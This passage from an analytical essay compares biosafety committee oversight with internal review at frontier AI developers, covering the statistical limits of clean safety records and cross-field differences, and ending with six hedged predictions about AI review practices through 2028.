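Dangerous work with poor review now looks unlikely. But the other two explanations, low hazard and good review, predict a clean record equally well, so the record can't help the inspector choose between them. An inspector who began by thinking low hazard three times as likely as good review would still think so after another 30 clean years.

Other evidence can help decide between the two equally likely explanations. Suppose 90 percent of committees that review well have proper minutes, but only 30 percent of those that review poorly do. If the inspector asks a committee for its minutes and it has none, the odds that it reviews poorly rise from even to seven to one. This is why Edward Hammond's requests for minutes revealed more about the committees than decades without an epidemic did.

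Most of the work turned out to be much less dangerous than scientists had feared in 1974, so the record doesn't show that weak committees were enough for dangerous work. It also doesn't show that they were useless.

The statistical "rule of three" estimates how high the risk of an accident could be when none has occurred. If each of n independent trials has the same chance p of an accident, the chance of having none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest risk that would still leave a 5 percent chance of a clean record. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small risks the answer is close to 3/n. After 3,000 experiments without an accident, for example, the 95 percent upper limit is about one accident per 1,000 experiments.

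A clean record is useful evidence about the risk of needlesticks, but much less useful for pandemics. Thirty years without a disaster give an upper limit of about 3/30, or 10 percent, on the chance of one each year, which is too high to show that the work is safe. The illustrative safety case by Buhl and colleagues set its limit at one in ten million a year, which would take about 30 million years without a disaster to confirm from experience alone.

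The rule also assumes that the trials are alike. A thousand experiments with a weakened gut bacterium reveal almost nothing about one that helps bird flu spread between mammals. Frontier AI models are even less alike, because developers build each one to be more capable than the last. Even if ten training runs were identical in every way that mattered, a clean record across all ten would only put the upper limit at about 26 percent per run. (The shortcut's 3/10 is a little too high for so few trials.)

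### Whether the features caused the failings

Montana State's committee could learn about the engineered bacteria in the elm trees only from the researcher, who reported them more than three weeks after releasing them. Committees could go years without keeping minutes because NIH didn't collect them.

It is harder to show that self-interest made committees lenient. Most chairs told GAO in 1987 that their committees rarely or never refused a proposal, but they were mostly thinking of routine laboratory work. Thirteen committees had also reviewed proposals to release engineered organisms outdoors, which was newer and more worrying, and two of them had rejected at least one. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some committees could refuse a project that looked risky.

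The Federal Select Agent Program, an outside regulator, is a useful comparison. Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) examined it in *Catching bugs* as a possible model for AI regulation. From 2014 to 2021 the program received 113 requests to do experiments that might fall into its restricted categories. Only 20 did, and it denied eight of them. That 40 percent refusal rate is hard to compare with an IBC's because these 20 were among the riskiest experiments in the country. The eight denials were 7 percent of all 113 requests, so a committee chair might also call them rare.

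A light workload may partly explain why some committees rarely met. A quarter of the public-sector committees in GAO's survey had not held a full meeting about recombinant DNA in two years. Thirteen percent had reviewed no recombinant DNA proposals in the past year, and another 40 percent had reviewed between one and five.

Companies that registered with NIH had profits at stake but still followed the Guidelines more closely than universities did, which counts against blaming self-interest for poor compliance. Hadshar (2023), in *An overview of standards in biosafety and biosecurity*, reports that Paul Berg, one of the organizers of Asilomar, also believed that companies complied better. Hadshar thinks this is probably because they had more money and worried more about liability, but is only 60 percent confident that voluntary compliance is sometimes higher than compulsory compliance. If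 that is right, a conflict of interest does less damage when an institution expects to be held liable for its mistakes.

Hardly any data exist that would help to separate these causes. Hadshar was 90 percent confident that the evidence base for biosafety and biosecurity standards is poor. A biorisk expert interviewed for the study said that much of the field was "flying ~blind" because nobody collects outcome data, such as the number of incidents per laboratory per year. So the premise about causes is fairly well supported for unreported projects and missing records, but poorly supported for lenient decisions.

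### How alike the two fields are

The most important feature of IBCs is that their reviewers work for, or are appointed by, the organization that wants the work done, and AI developers' committees share it. The two kinds of committee differ in several other ways, most of which could make AI review either better or worse.

A university may have hundreds of active biosafety protocols, and refusing one costs a laboratory a grant at most. A frontier developer does only a few very large training runs a year, so its reviewers can spend weeks on each, and runs of that size are hard to hide from them. But large runs are also expensive, which makes them harder to refuse. By the time the reviewers see a safety case, the company may have reserved the computing power and planned its next product around the model.

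Biologists often know a good deal about a hazard before they start. NIH can sort familiar organisms into risk groups, whereas an AI developer discovers many of a model's abilities during training or later. Approval before a training run is therefore based on weaker information. But unlike a virologist, who can't undo an infection, a developer can save copies of a model during training, test each one, and go back to an earlier copy if something goes wrong.

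Commercial rivalry probably makes AI review worse than biosafety review. Scientists race each other too, but the agency that funds much of their work also sets the safety rules and can withdraw the money. An AI developer that delays a model may lose customers to a competitor that didn't. stepanlos (2023), who disclaims expertise in biosafety, points to another missing incentive in *Biosafety Regulations (BMBL) and their relevance for AI*. Laboratory workers are the first to fall ill if containment fails, so a laboratory has an obvious reason to be careful, while an AI developer's staff face no such immediate danger. stepanlos concludes that similar guidelines for AI may need legal force. The danger to staff is a useful incentive, but it isn't reliable even in biology, since Texas A&M failed to report an infection in its own worker.

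The harm from AI is also less local. A laboratory's neighbors can go to the city council, as they did in Cambridge, but the people an AI model might hurt could live anywhere and may never have heard of the developer. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can withdraw it from all its users at once. It can't do that once someone has published or stolen the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

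Vermeer (2024), in the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, notes that genetic engineering nearly always involves cell cultures or human subjects, which are already subject to strict laws, whereas the end products of AI development are digital and so harder to control physically. Large training runs need many chips in one place, however, so regulators can find a run more easily than they can track the model afterwards.

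Vermeer also thinks that genetic engineers broadly agreed about the risks of their technology, even when they disagreed about what to do, and that AI researchers have no similar consensus. Vermeer may overstate the problem this poses for internal review, because people can support the same precautions for different reasons. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 51 experts from AI developers, universities and other organizations. About 98 percent agreed that developers should review research internally before publishing it, and the same share supported outside audits of models. Having developers scrutinize one another was among the least popular of the 50 practices, with about 15 percent against it. The survey measured what experts said companies should do, and recommending a practice is much easier than carrying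 it out.

Outside expertise is scarcer in AI. Anderson-Samways and Acharya found that federal inspectors in the select agent program mostly had the knowledge they needed but could use more training. The two researchers doubted that governments could hire AI experts as easily. Outsiders may also lack basic facts. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns that governments generally can't tell which AI systems a company uses internally or whether it follows its own safety rules. California now receives summaries of some companies' assessments of internal use, but the companies write the summaries themselves.

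An AI developer's committee is probably under more pressure to approve than a university's, and outsiders have less to check its decisions against. Utah State's biosafety committee may have gone ten years without meeting, but such a lapse is hard to imagine at a company whose releases make the news.

### What earlier comparisons concluded

Researchers have often compared AI with other dangerous technologies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works on the nuclear analogy alone, and concludes that such analogies can inform policy even when the fields differ substantially. Fewer writers have compared AI with biosafety, and most have examined its rules or the Asilomar conference, paying little attention to how the committees performed.

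Vermeer is the most favorable to the precedent. He notes that Asilomar and the pause before it are widely regarded as a success, and suggests that a model like the one used for genetic engineering might suit AI that is easy to obtain but potentially very dangerous. He credits the success to a small community with shared norms and a narrow, technical question to settle, and predicts that a moratorium on AI research would fail without agreement on the risks. His explanation of why scientists accepted the rules is reasonable, but we can't tell from the clean safety record whether the rules worked.

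Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, pay the closest attention to the committees. Their subject is narrower than frontier AI, since they want to control new pathogen data that could teach an AI model to design dangerous viruses. They draw four lessons from NIH's history:

- Rules should be clear enough that like cases get the same answer. Asking scientists what they "reasonably anticipated" leaves too much to local judgment.
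- A neutral body should enforce the rules, one that neither funds the researchers nor opposes them.
- Researchers should get a decision by a guaranteed date and be able to appeal. NIH's own committees for access to genetic data can take months, and appealing their decisions is difficult or impossible.
- The rules should cover everyone, including companies without government grants.

The paper concludes that leaving the whole process to self-regulation is "likely inappropriate" for this kind of risk, but it would keep local committees. A researcher would classify the data first, an institutional or regional committee would check the classification, and a new independent board would write the rules and review the most worrying experiments itself. If Congress didn't act, NIH or a similar agency would issue the first version of the rules, as NIH did in the 1970s. That is practical, but it could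 recreate the arrangement the paper criticizes, because Congress never replaced the NIH Guidelines.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya favor a license for high-risk AI development, including research before release. They think the select agent program has made the United States safer, and interviewed three former officials of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who all considered its registration process effective. The former inspectors among them may be inclined to think well of inspections, but the third official worked at a laboratory that the program inspects. She did complain that one of her researchers faced a year's wait to register. Anderson-Samways and Acharya see the program's fixed list as its main weakness, because the worst biological risks may come from pathogens that nobody has made yet. They prefer Canada's system, which combines a list with an assessment of each project's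 risks.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) looks for precedents for regulating how companies use their own products before selling them, focusing on dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides. These cases were selected partly because regulators already oversee them, so they are good evidence that such oversight is possible but don't show how common it is or how well it works.

A more recent review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), recommends both institutional and independent review of AI-enabled biological research, before the work begins and while it continues. Most of these writers would have outsiders check internal review or set its rules. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw on much the same history and none of them had data showing how many accidents any committee prevented. In *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media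 Research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) listed biosafety officers, audits and ethics boards as possible models for machine learning, but warned that a practice may exist in another field without being widely used or doing any good.

### Six predictions

The predictions below are inferences from the biosafety record, adjusted for the differences between biosafety and AI development. Nobody has tested them, and the percentages are rough judgments. The predictions cover the companies that train the most capable models, through the end of 2028.

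| Prediction | Confidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Some important work will bypass internal review | 85% | Auditors compare computing logs with committee records at several developers and find no important gaps |
| Committees will seldom refuse a run or release outright | 80% | A developer's records show refusals in more than one in ten reviewed cases |
| Developers will not publish the reasons for individual decisions unless a law requires it | 85% | Two or more developers regularly publish their reviewers' reasons and main objections by choice |
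| Committees at different companies will vary widely in strictness | 75% | Several committees assess the same safety case and nearly all reach the same decision |
| Regulators will rarely penalize a developer for poor internal review | 70% | Regulators impose three or more such penalties |
| Reviewers will concentrate on containment and seldom ask whether to train a model at all | 65% | Committees refuse well-contained runs because of what the models might be able to do |

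Work will bypass review mainly because the people who want to go ahead will decide whether the rule applies to them. They may honestly think that a small trial isn't a release, or that a routine test wouldn't interest a safety committee. Microsoft's early tests in India fit this pattern, which is one reason for the high confidence. The prediction will remain untested unless somebody compares the logs with the records, and a lack of findings without that comparison shouldn't count as support.

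Refusals will be rare partly for innocent reasons. Staff will fix obvious problems before a review and won't submit projects they expect reviewers to reject. In GAO's survey, 81 percent of public-sector chairs and 72 percent of company chairs said their biosafety committees approved proposals without changes more than half the time. The cost of a large training run will further discourage refusals. Delays and restrictions should be more common, since they let a company protect most of its investment. Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, and SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* calls this an "ad hoc success" because it depended on a single company's choice. Another company, or Anthropic under more pressure, might have chosen differently.

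A developer gains little by publishing its reviewers' objections, and a lawyer could quote them after an accident. Universities had similar worries, and many released their biosafety committees' minutes only when pressed. Boston University posted its minutes voluntarily, so a developer might do the same, especially if it needs to win back public trust.

Committees will differ between companies because each company writes its own thresholds and chooses its own reviewers. IFP's *Mitigating risks from dual use research* says that universities defined dual-use research differently even under a common federal policy, and proposes that NIH check a sample of their reviews for consistency. AI companies start with larger differences. They may become more alike as staff move between them and as they answer the same questions under the European Union's code of practice, so this prediction is less certain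 than the one about records.

The biosafety record suggests that penalties for AI developers will be very rare. In 1987, only 5 percent of committees had suspended an approval in the previous two years, and 4 percent had reported a violation to NIH. Even the select agent program, with inspectors and legal powers, suspended or revoked only ten registrations from 2003 through 2016. Assuming about 300 institutions were registered throughout, that is roughly one a year for every 420 institutions. At that rate, the chance that any of six AI developers would receive such a penalty within two years is about 3 percent.

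That figure is surely too low for AI, because regulators and the press watch these companies far more closely than they watched a typical laboratory. The European Commission may soon open formal investigations. Governments can also act abruptly, without any review procedure. According to SecureBio, the US Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using Claude Fable after the company released it to the public. Such an order penalizes or restricts a product, but may leave the committee that approved it unchanged.

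Reviewers will concentrate on containment because they can check it. An engineer can try to reach the internet from inside a test environment, but no comparable test can show whether the world would be better off without a model. Company leaders are also likely to keep the decision about whether to build a model for themselves, since it determines what the company sells. This prediction is the least certain because reviewers are already expected to consider misuse under AI safety frameworks, which IBCs never were under the NIH Guidelines.

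China may provide the first good test. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that Chinese rules issued in 2026 require institutional ethics committees for AI, with different levels of review. An ethics committee has more reason than a safety committee to ask whether a project should go ahead. If these committees start rejecting well-contained projects because they think the work shouldn't be done, and the companies accept those decisions, then internal committees can do more than the biosafety record suggests.
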